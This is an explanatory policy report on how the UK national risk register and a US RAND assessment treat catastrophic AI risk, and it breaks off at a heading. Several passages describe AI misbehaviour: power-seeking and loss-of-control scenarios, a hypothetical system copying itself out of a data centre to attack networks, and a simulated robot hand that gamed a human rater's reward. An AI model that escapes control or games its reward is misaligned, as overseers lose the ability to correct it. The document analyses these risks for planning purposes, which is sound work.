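# Catastrophic AI Risks in National Risk Registers

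## What a national risk register is

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it plans for, such as floods, blackouts and terrorist attacks, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The British government has published one since 2008, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, and released its latest edition in July 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios in that edition. The British register is a good example to study because the government publishes its scoring scales alongside the scores, and a public inquiry has released parts of the internal method.

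A register exists to help people prepare. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the UK's register, calls it a planning tool for professionals and warns against reading it as a prediction in its press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The UK government's previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025), is intended for voluntary organisations, businesses (including those that run critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the findings. The general public gets household advice on a separate website. Local planners also use the register. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the emergency services, councils and other front-line bodies to assess the risk of emergencies in their own areas, and the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi agency community risk register* builds on the national list.

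Much of this planning is for consequences, whatever their cause. A flood, a bomb and a factory explosion can all fill the same hospitals, so planners estimate how many casualties to prepare for. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) illustrates this with made-up numbers. If the worst plausible riot would injure 50 people, an industrial accident 200, a terrorist attack 400 and a flood 1,000, the planning assumption for mass casualties is 1,000. A register built on this principle doesn't need to include every danger, only enough to cover the consequences a country could plausibly face. The capacity built to handle those consequences also gives some protection against unforeseen events.

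### From classified assessment to public list

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which officials use inside government and share with local planners. Until 2019 the Cabinet Office produced two internal assessments, one of domestic emergencies over the next five years and one of wider security risks over the next twenty. It then merged them so it could compare a terrorist attack directly with a storm. The scoring now covers the next two to five years. The 2019 edition dealt with the next twenty years in an annex of papers on future trends.

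Each risk has an owner, normally the government department that handles the subject day to day. The health department, for instance, owned the risk of an influenza pandemic in the 2019 assessment. The owner writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and effects. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work, as the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes.

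A risk must meet several criteria to be included, according to an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The event must be a credible possibility within two years. In general, this means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for attacks, credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. The harm must also be large enough to pose a major challenge for responders. Officials leave out scenarios whose consequences closely resemble those of a more likely risk already on the list. Proposed risks that don't meet the criteria, for example because their impact looks too small or there is too little evidence to assess them, go onto a list of risks under review.

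The public version omits some detail. Where individual entries would reveal too much, the government groups several sensitive scenarios under one heading and publishes the average of their scores. It withholds some highly sensitive subjects altogether. The government may therefore have assessed a risk that does not appear in the public register.

### Acute risks, chronic risks and the reasonable worst case

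The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or an attack. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term pressure that wears down security, the economy or a way of life, and it can make acute risks more likely or more severe. The standard example is climate change, which makes acute risks such as floods and wildfires more likely. The British government classifies AI as a chronic risk.

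The 2019 assessment still scored some chronic problems alongside acute ones. To fit organised crime into the format, it defined the scenario as a significant increase in activity over a set period, but it notes that this was awkward for something that does harm every day. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them in a separate document.

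For an acute risk, officials score the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They use the same standard for every risk because scores could not be meaningfully compared if one department scored an average flood and another scored the most terrible cyber attack it could imagine. The likelihood in the register therefore applies only to the chosen scenario, and the wider class of events may be a good deal more probable. In 2019 the Cabinet Office gave the example of animal disease, where a specific outbreak of foot and mouth disease may be unlikely but the chance that one of the many other exotic animal diseases breaks out is much higher.

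### The scales

Each acute risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and the two scores determine its position on a grid. The table shows the likelihood bands, which are the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and three of the 2025 edition's example impact indicators.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
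| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic. Each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below it, and each step in cost is tenfold. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every event in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The lowest band is wide. The entry threshold, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, comes to about 0.005% over five years, so a risk that barely clears it and one forty times as likely can both score 1.

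The percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious ones. The window is shorter for malicious risks because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. Risks in the same column of the grid can therefore have different annual probabilities. For example, a 10% chance over five years is roughly 2% a year, while a 10% chance over two years is roughly 5% a year.

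Officials also make the two kinds of estimate differently. For a storm, they can use records and models. For an attack, they weigh possible attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2019 that it had less confidence in the figures for attacks, and that its method tended to skew them towards the more likely side of the grid. Each entry therefore has a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines extending from the plotted point.

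Impact covers seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services such as health care, energy, water, food and transport
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the borders
- international order, including the country's foreign relations

Departments score each dimension from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. In the 2025 edition, the government describes combining the seven scores into a single overall score. In the 2026 guide, it describes the result as driven by the most severe consequences. Neither description gives a formula, and the difference could matter for a risk that does enormous damage in one dimension and little in the rest.

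### One entry, read through

The pandemic is number 56 in the 2026 edition, with an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance. The likelihood covers five years because a natural outbreak is non-malicious. The scenario is "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, and it assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Health and social care would face much heavier demand for several years.

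An earlier Cabinet Office edition of the scenario is more specific. It describes a respiratory pandemic that nobody has managed to slow, in which 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die, with an emergency stage of at least nine months. If those ratios still hold, a country of about 69 million people would have about 34 million ill, 1.4 million in hospital and around 860,000 dead. That is more than 800 times the number of deaths needed for a score of 5. A failure of the water supply sits in the same square of the 2026 grid, because any harm above the top threshold scores 5, however far above it is.

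The likelihood ratings need the same care. Like the register, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses reasonable worst-case scenarios and a five-year window. Yet GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the health agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, one band higher than the register does. The two figures may be compatible, since the agency may have scored a milder pandemic, which is more likely than a severe one. Its experts may also have judged the odds differently.

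### Three meanings of catastrophe

In the British register, "catastrophic" means only an impact score of 5. Officials score mainly the effects inside the country, even when the event happens abroad, so a nationwide power cut can score 5 even if it barely affects the rest of the world.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life, or of collapse, across much of the world. Existential risk is a narrower and more severe category, covering human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. All of these could receive the same score on the British scale, because it has no score above 5.

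Politicians use these words loosely. In the foreword to a progress report on the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), ministers write that biological risks "pose an existential threat to our way of life", citing COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic far exceeded the register's threshold for a catastrophe, but it did not threaten human survival. A reader who took "existential threat" in its technical sense would badly misjudge what the government had assessed.

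### Five threats from advanced AI

Researchers and officials who worry about advanced AI describe many routes to disaster, five of which are convenient to compare. Power-seeking AI is a system that acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task or its overseers allow, possibly until people can no longer correct or stop it. Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to establish what is true and use it to make decisions. AI could hasten this decline by flooding public debate with persuasive falsehoods. Concentration of power occurs when a small number of people or groups gain economic, political or military power and the checks on them weaken, as AI takes over work that once needed many people's cooperation. AI-enabled pathogen design is the use of AI to create or modify a disease agent that could cause an outbreak. In a great-power arms race, rival states build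 and deploy AI faster than they can make it safe because they fear falling behind.

The five threats are grouped this way to compare documents, and governments rarely use these names in their registers. In the 2025 edition, for example, the British government lists "disinformation and misinformation" and "impacts from expansion of engineering biology" among its chronic risks. Each overlaps with one of the five threats but also covers much that is unrelated to AI.

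The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do and what dangers they bring. More than 100 experts provided guidance, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park initiated the series, but the writers have full discretion over the text and make no specific policy recommendations.

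## How the United Kingdom classifies AI risk

AI first appeared in the British National Risk Register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. The government now classifies it as a chronic risk. The register doesn't include scores for chronic risks, so it doesn't show how likely or how damaging officials think an AI disaster would be. Officials have recorded such estimates in a separate register of AI risks, which the government promised to publish in 2024 but apparently never did.

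### The 2023 and 2025 registers

In the 2023 edition, the UK government assessed 89 acute risks and discussed AI briefly outside that list, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. It called AI a risk it was still examining, with "implications spanning chronic and acute risks", which is less definite than the label it uses now. Its two examples were a rise in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Both are gradual, and it gave no example of an acute AI risk.

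The government had just removed chronic risks from the main list because emergency planners find a list of discrete events easier to use, and because chronic risks tend to call for changes in strategy and policy. Speed does not fully separate the two kinds of risk, since the government wrote that chronic risks develop over a longer period "generally, but not always". The passage on AI was probably not based on a score, because officials had left chronic risks out of the classified assessment they completed in autumn 2022. Most of the passage described policy, including plans for the first global summit on AI safety and for a central team to monitor AI risks. Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers.

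*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, confirms that the government again referred to AI as a chronic risk in January 2025. The foreword to that month's edition of the register, the UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a fault in widely used security software crashed computers around the world, as evidence of how far a technical failure can spread. In 2026, the government added an acute entry based on that outage.

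### How officials analysed the chronic risks

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published the Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. They judged that probability estimates work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems, so they used foresight methods, which explore several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them.

The UK government says it analysed the risks in three steps. It first gathered evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge that evidence. It then worked out how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios where available and workshops otherwise. Finally, it mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. All but one of the 26 risks have a chapter (the government is still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption). No chapter gives a likelihood score or an overall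 impact score, so readers can't use the document to rank AI against climate change, or either of them against a pandemic.

This kind of foresight is also less suited to finding the worst case. Officials must describe the worst plausible version of an acute risk. For chronic risks, the government offers readers a workshop exercise and warns that such discussions often become too utopian or too dystopian, when the future will most likely mix good and bad. Its sample scenario involving AI is a fairly mild one in which criminals use AI to design ransomware, attacks increase, and companies can't hire enough security staff to cope. The advice is for readers, but it comes from the same toolkit the team used for its own analysis.

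### The chapter on AI

The AI chapter is four pages long and deals mainly with frontier AI. The government acknowledges in its definition of the risk that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. It also reports, citing a 2023 review, that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months.

Most of the harms the government goes on to describe were already familiar in 2025. AI systems can produce biased decisions, attackers can corrupt the data used to train them, and criminals can use them for fraud or to make child sexual abuse material. Automation could put people out of work and shrink the tax base. The government also mentions privacy, copyright, energy use and unequal access to AI between countries.

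According to the chapter's brief outlook, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media in the short term, especially among people who have lost jobs, and open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. The government is unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create over the longer term. It adds that "an AI arms race may ensue" as countries seek economic and military advantage, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. For this possibility, it cites one of its own news releases from 2024, whose title urges the UK and its allies to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race". The release treats the race as already under way.

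The chapter ends with a diagram linking AI to seven other risks.

| Linked risk | Type | How AI could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | acute | people may use frontier AI to design bioweapons |
| Cyber attack | acute | attackers could carry out more sophisticated attacks |
| Disinformation and misinformation | chronic | false content becomes more convincing |
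| Dominance of global technology companies | chronic | the companies that own frontier AI gain further power |
| Serious and organised crime | chronic | gangs become more effective and harder to detect |
| Fraud and illicit finance | chronic | fraud becomes more convincing and easier to carry out at scale |
| Disproportionate impact on vulnerable people | chronic | biased data cause harm, and job losses could increase inequality |

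The chapter has only one line about bioweapons, with no evidence for the claim and no estimate of how much AI would help an attacker. The link to technology companies has more support, because this chapter and the one on those companies together describe a loop in which market power funds AI and AI adds to market power. In the chapter on the companies, the government explains that their dominance gives them more money to develop AI models, which "concentrates AI risk".

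Four of the five threats introduced earlier therefore appear in the AI chapter in some form: damage to public knowledge, concentration of power, pathogen design and an arms race. Power-seeking AI is missing. In every case of deliberate misuse in the diagram, a person or organisation is using the AI, and the chapter has no scenario in which people lose control of the system. It cites the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as an example of how the UK is reducing the risks.

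The cross-cutting analysis at the end of the document has no such scenario either. In it, officials count the connections between risks to find which ones matter most to the whole network. Challenges to international institutions have the largest number of direct effects on other risks, partly because countries that can't coordinate will struggle to regulate new technologies. State threats have the most connections overall. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it, so the government concludes that this dominance needs its own targeted measures. AI isn't among the risks that stand out. The government mentions it mainly as a technology with both benefits and dangers, and gives the example of combining AI and engineering biology to design new vaccines.

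The number of links a risk has on the map is a poor measure of how catastrophic it could be. Each link has a direction and either worsens or eases the other risk, but the map's key doesn't show the size of the effect. Helping someone design a bioweapon would count the same as helping someone write a better scam email, so a risk with few links could still be the most dangerous one on the list.

### AI in the 2026 register

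The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* and an accompanying guide on 14 July 2026. The guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

Defence Online (2026) reported that the edition added seven risks, at a time when AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The additions named in the guide and by Defence Online include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, interference in democracy, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the 2024 outage. None of these has AI in its title. The government says it continues to monitor how AI affects risks already in the register, such as cyber attacks. AI can automate these attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled attackers to carry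 them out.

The guide also explains how AI should enter the scoring. Whenever officials update the national assessment or the register, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The government's examples of chronic risks include AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains. This requirement is firmer than the one for risks that occur together. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, wrote in March that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

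The owner of the risk of a cyber attack on the water supply would have to consider whether AI makes such an attack easier. The owner of the risk of a biological attack would have to consider whether AI makes it easier to design a weapon. For malicious risks, attackers' capability already counts towards the likelihood, so the likelihood should rise if AI makes them more capable. But the government does not explain in the guide how strong the evidence has to be, or how it should change a score.

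The effect of AI is hard to see in the published scores. The grouped entry for cyber attacks has an impact score of 3 and a likelihood score of 4 on both the 2023 and the 2026 grids. Officials may still have considered AI. The likelihood band is wide enough that the estimated chance could have tripled without changing the score. Defences may also have improved along with the attacks, and averaging the grouped scenarios could hide a change in any one of them.

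A larger problem is that the rule covers AI only through acute risks already on the list. For example, the department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on the water supply has to consider how AI affects that risk. If the list has no entry for an AI system that its developers can't stop, no risk owner has to gather evidence about one. Other entries might cover part of the danger, such as an attack by the system on the power grid, but the owner of that entry would be thinking about human attackers who use AI as a tool.

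### The unpublished AI risk register

The government does have a document that covers loss of control, the AI Risk Register. In autumn 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy makers and AI experts who identify and assess AI risks and keep the register. In February 2024, DSIT told an MP that the register lists individual risks and outlines the likelihood and impact of each. The minister Saqib Bhatti explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the team also identifies a risk owner in the relevant part of government. The register therefore resembles the national register in form, although it isn't clear whether the two use the same scales.

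Ministers originally meant to publish the register. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a February 2024 policy paper, promised targeted consultations on it. Ministers also told Parliament that a call for evidence would begin that spring. When an MP asked how many risks the register contained, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave no number and repeated that publication would start in the spring.

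The government changed that summer. In September, an MP asked whether the new ministers planned to introduce an AI risk register, and Feryal Clark replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the department had introduced one in 2023. In December, a member of the House of Lords asked what had become of the register announced in February. Lord Vallance, in a separate answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), wrote that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, but gave no date for publication. The government does not appear to have released any part of the register since, and what outsiders know about it comes from parliamentary answers like these.

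Jarvis gave the most informative of these answers on 25 February 2026, after an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether it would. He wrote that the government keeps all the entries under review and had already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that DSIT's register covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not describe the scenarios or say how officials had scored them, so nobody outside government can tell whether they concern a brief failure at one company or something much worse.

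Other answers added little. On 5 March, Kanishka Narayan, then a DSIT minister, answered a question about how his department defines loss of control. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models could behave in unintended ways and that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced systems. On the same day, another MP asked what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. Narayan pointed to the National Security Strategy and the work of the AI Security Institute, but did not mention the AI Risk Register.

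In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, which kept the AI Risk Register, and divided its work among three departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. AI regulation went to the enlarged business department, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported, and critics feared that the change would weaken the government's focus on AI safety. It is unclear who now keeps the AI Risk Register. The change could also help, because the officials who coordinate the national register and those who study loss of control at the institute now work in the same department, the Cabinet Office.

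### Should AI also be an acute risk?

The government argues that AI is a chronic risk because it changes the likelihood and severity of many different events, from fraud to biological attacks, which a single entry could not represent. Most of what a government can do about AI risk, such as regulation, testing and international agreements, is policy work that takes years. Existing plans would also cover some of the harm, since hospitals need the same generators in a long power cut whether a storm or an AI system caused it.

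Uncertainty is another reason for the government to be cautious, because an acute entry needs a specific scenario and a likelihood. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, says the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents are highly uncertain, and describes this as a difficulty for policy makers. If officials invented a scenario mainly to fill a gap in the register, it could give planners false confidence.

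The opposing argument is that some AI emergencies would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. For example, if an AI system copied itself out of its developer's data centre and began attacking other networks, someone would have to decide within hours which systems to isolate and who had the authority to shut them down. A new regulation or testing programme would take too long to help.

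Support for this view in Westminster is indirect. The MP's question of February 2026 comes closest to a formal request for an acute entry. A month earlier, in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* debate, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The peer also quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Both remarks are about how serious the danger is, and neither is a proposal to put it in the register.

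The government already lists both chronic and acute risks for several subjects. Changes in the nature of terrorism are a chronic risk, and a terrorist attack is an acute one. Cyber security threats and animal diseases are also chronic risks, while cyber attacks and a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease are acute. Calling AI a chronic risk therefore doesn't justify omitting a sudden AI emergency from the acute risks. The government would need another reason, such as a lack of evidence or an existing entry that covers the same consequences, and Jarvis gave neither in his answer.

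The gap may be due more to experience than to principle. In the 2026 guide, the government attributes several changes to the 2024 IT outage, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and reported cyber attacks on water companies. If it treats AI the same way, it will probably add an acute entry after a serious incident. But it doesn't always wait for one, as the "disease X" entry shows. Planners can use a long history of pandemics to score that scenario, and they have no comparable record for loss of control. Still, they don't need to know the exact cause of an emergency to plan for it.

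The AI Risk Register makes it harder to argue that loss of control is too uncertain to score. The department wrote in 2024 that the register outlines the likelihood and impact of each risk, and Jarvis wrote in 2026 that it includes loss-of-control scenarios. If both descriptions are still accurate, officials have already made some estimate of how likely such a scenario is and how much harm it would do to the country. The estimate may be rough and may not fit the national scales, but publishing it would let outside experts challenge it, as they can with the scores for floods and pandemics.

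## How other governments assess AI as an extreme risk

In 2022, the United States Congress ordered an assessment of dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or end it, a much wider task than the British register's. The study covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Its researchers considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe too uncertain to estimate, and found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from people within 30 years. The federal government has since promised its own national risk register but doesn't appear to have published one.

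### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022. Congress put the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of the assessment and told them to coordinate with much of the government, including the Pentagon and NASA.

The Act, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. It defines existential risk more narrowly than many researchers do, as the potential for human extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would destroy humanity's prospects without killing everyone, so under American law it could be a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

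The Act's examples of threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. That last phrase is broad enough to cover both deliberate misuse of an AI system and unintended failures. The list does not name AI, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA chose it as the technology to study.

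Congress wanted expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also wanted separate estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next decade. The list of threats had to be comprehensive, including very unlikely ones.

British officials look two to five years ahead and generally leave out risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. Congress wanted the US list to include two sizes of asteroid, and only the smaller would meet that British test. An asteroid about 300 metres wide, which could devastate a whole country, strikes roughly once every 100,000 years and would only just qualify. One about three kilometres wide, which could devastate the planet, strikes about once every 10 million years and would be a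 hundred times too rare.

The first report was due in December 2023, with another every ten years after that. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes in that time, but it is a long time to wait for a new assessment of AI.

Congress also ordered a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, including one that destroys critical infrastructure or takes it offline for a long time. Officials must test it in an exercise within a year of adding it to federal plans. The strategy isn't tied to any particular cause, so in principle it would also apply to a disaster that began with AI.

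### Six dangers without a common score

DHS and FEMA gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for DHS. RAND announced the result at the end of October 2024 in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The findings are the researchers' own and don't necessarily reflect DHS's views, so they are better read as expert advice to the government than as an official rating.

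*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the six dangers by asking the same questions about each: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. It does not use probability as the main basis for comparison, arguing that the dangers differ so much that a common probability score would hide more information than it revealed. For example, nobody can count past AI catastrophes the way geologists count past eruptions.

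| Danger | What the researchers report about likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | about once every 15,000 years | clear geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet | from once a century (city-sized damage) to once every 10 million years (global damage) | geological record and astronomical observation |
| Climate change | warming of 2°C likely; warming above 4°C under 1% | good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
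| Nuclear war | published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | natural pandemics becoming more likely | strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | little data and little rigorous modelling |

The researchers didn't rank the six risks, so the study can't show whether AI is more or less dangerous than a pandemic. But it does show that the evidence on AI is among the weakest. Nuclear war, like AI risk, depends on human decisions, and estimates of its likelihood vary too widely to offer much guidance. However, researchers know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, while for AI they lack both a reliable estimate of the likelihood and an agreed account of the damage.

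The quality of evidence also varies within a single danger. Willis and colleagues chart the dangers by geographic reach and quality of evidence, and they plot AI twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a broadly capable system whose goals conflict with people's. They also plot natural and intentional pandemics separately. A single register entry for AI, such as the British chronic risk, combines problems that researchers understand to very different degrees.

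The researchers expect the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the danger from the other four to grow. They can't say with any confidence how much the danger from AI will grow.

### AI as an amplifier

The AI chapter mainly argues that AI makes other dangers worse, which the researchers compare to pouring petrol on a fire. An asteroid or a nuclear weapon destroys things directly, whereas AI does harm only through the people and machines that act on its output.

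They describe two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In the first, someone who already wants to cause a disaster uses AI to get information or to exploit a weakness in a system that relies on AI. In the second, an AI system with influence over something important acts against people's goals without anyone intending it.

The second route often starts with a specification failure, in which a system learns a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and had a person reward it whenever it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the reward. A system can also fail because the world differs from its training data. One study found that facial-analysis software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8%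 of lighter-skinned men. Unrepresentative training data can produce this kind of gap.

These examples are small, and most come from laboratories or ordinary products. They show that AI systems fail in the ways described, but not that such a failure could grow into a global disaster. Willis and colleagues go through the existing dangers one at a time to make that connection.

They first consider nuclear war. They think the simplest scenario, in which a badly designed AI system launches a weapon by itself, is the least likely. They consider it much more likely that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation. A country might also trust its AI enough to believe it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Even without a crisis, using AI for military deception could feed an arms race and erode trust between rivals.

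The concern about pandemics is that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But the main experiment in this part of the chapter is about chemical weapons. Scientists took an AI system built for drug discovery, changed its goal to reward toxicity, and got designs for new chemical weapons. A toxic chemical can't spread from person to person, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pandemics. Willis and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model proposed a cover story for obtaining a pandemic agent. They note that an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to turn a design into a weapon.

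In the section on the environment, the researchers judge that people are about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe with AI as without it, and that this likelihood already seems high. This is one of the chapter's few direct comparisons of likelihood. They reason that an AI system told to maximise farm output might clear forests if nobody had given the forests a value, much as farmers and companies already do. They also see good reason to think that AI could reduce environmental damage by improving decisions.

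Finally, they consider the systems a society depends on. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day, and the researchers imagine AI causing much larger losses before anyone could step in. In politics, convincing fake images could weaken elections, journalism and trust in institutions. AI could also help hostile groups manipulate people and strengthen "fascist institutions". Whether such damage became a global catastrophe would depend mainly on how fragile and interconnected these systems already were.

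Most of these harms do not require AI more advanced than the systems available at the time or soon afterwards. The researchers nevertheless find too little evidence to conclude that the added pressure from AI would cause a global catastrophe within the 30 years the study covers.

### The chance of losing control

The last harm the chapter surveys is "global human disempowerment," a scenario very close to power-seeking AI. In it, an AI system becomes far more capable than people and pursues its own goals by taking power and resources from them.

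Willis and colleagues see "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and consider its likelihood over a century unknowable. They also find it unclear how a highly capable system would cause a catastrophe, even if people had lost control of it. They describe such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles, with little basis in evidence.

It is reasonable to ask for a pathway from AI to catastrophe. Each of the other five dangers has a mechanism that scientists can study, such as ash that blocks sunlight or a virus that spreads through the air. Planners can't do much with a scenario that goes from a very intelligent machine to the end of civilisation without explaining the steps in between.

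But the 30-year claim is more confident than the evidence allows. Elsewhere in the chapter, the researchers call AI risk deeply uncertain, meaning that experts don't know, or can't agree on, how to model it or what probabilities to use. Under those conditions, a lack of evidence for a scenario doesn't make it unlikely, and the researchers don't offer compelling evidence that it couldn't happen.

The works they cite for the claim also don't support it well. One is about AI consciousness, but a system wouldn't have to be conscious to resist being switched off. The other, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo), examines whether the sudden jumps in ability that researchers had reported were partly due to how they measured ability. Even if the jumps aren't real, steady progress could still produce a very capable system within 30 years.

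Willis and colleagues cite a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050. Spread evenly over the intervening years, that is roughly 1% in any five-year period, or about 30 times the chance of a supereruption. The AI figure is based on opinion, whereas the supereruption figure is based on evidence from rocks and ice cores. Willis and colleagues treat the survey results as a guide to what experts believe and a reason for more research, not as their own estimates.

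Their scepticism may already be out of date at RAND. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name loss of human control, alongside cyber attacks and bioweapons, as a potential catastrophic harm causing growing concern. They consulted 24 American experts on which laws and policies might reduce such risks. They are a different team and studied a different question, so this isn't a revised estimate, but they treated loss of control as a problem for policy makers.

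### No plan for recovery

For each danger, Willis and colleagues looked for ways to make the event less likely, interrupt the process that leads to harm, limit the damage, and respond and recover afterwards. Nearly all their suggestions for AI serve the first two aims. Developers could build safer systems or pause development until safety measures exist. People could keep control of high-risk decisions, monitor systems after release, and retain the ability to undo changes.

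AI is the only one of the six risks for which the researchers mark response and recovery as "not applicable". They do so because the routes to disaster and their outcomes are too uncertain. By contrast, governments can issue warnings and evacuate people for a supervolcanic eruption, although nobody knows a credible way to prevent one.

The British decision to treat AI only as a chronic risk would look sensible if nobody could usefully plan a response to an AI disaster.

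However, the researchers' own analysis suggests that some planning is possible. If AI mainly amplifies other dangers, many of its worst effects would be familiar ones, such as a pandemic, a nuclear exchange or a long power cut. The study lists responses to the first two. Willis and colleagues also note that civil defence and stronger government institutions would help with many, and possibly all, of the six dangers. But they can't specify a response to the AI system itself, such as how to find and shut down copies of it on other people's computers.

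Their general recommendations are similarly cautious. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and to write plans for a risk once there is adequate evidence about it. For AI, such evidence might come only from a serious incident. They partly address this problem by also asking governments to plan for uncertainties that research can't resolve, for example by testing plans against many scenarios.

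### The promised American register

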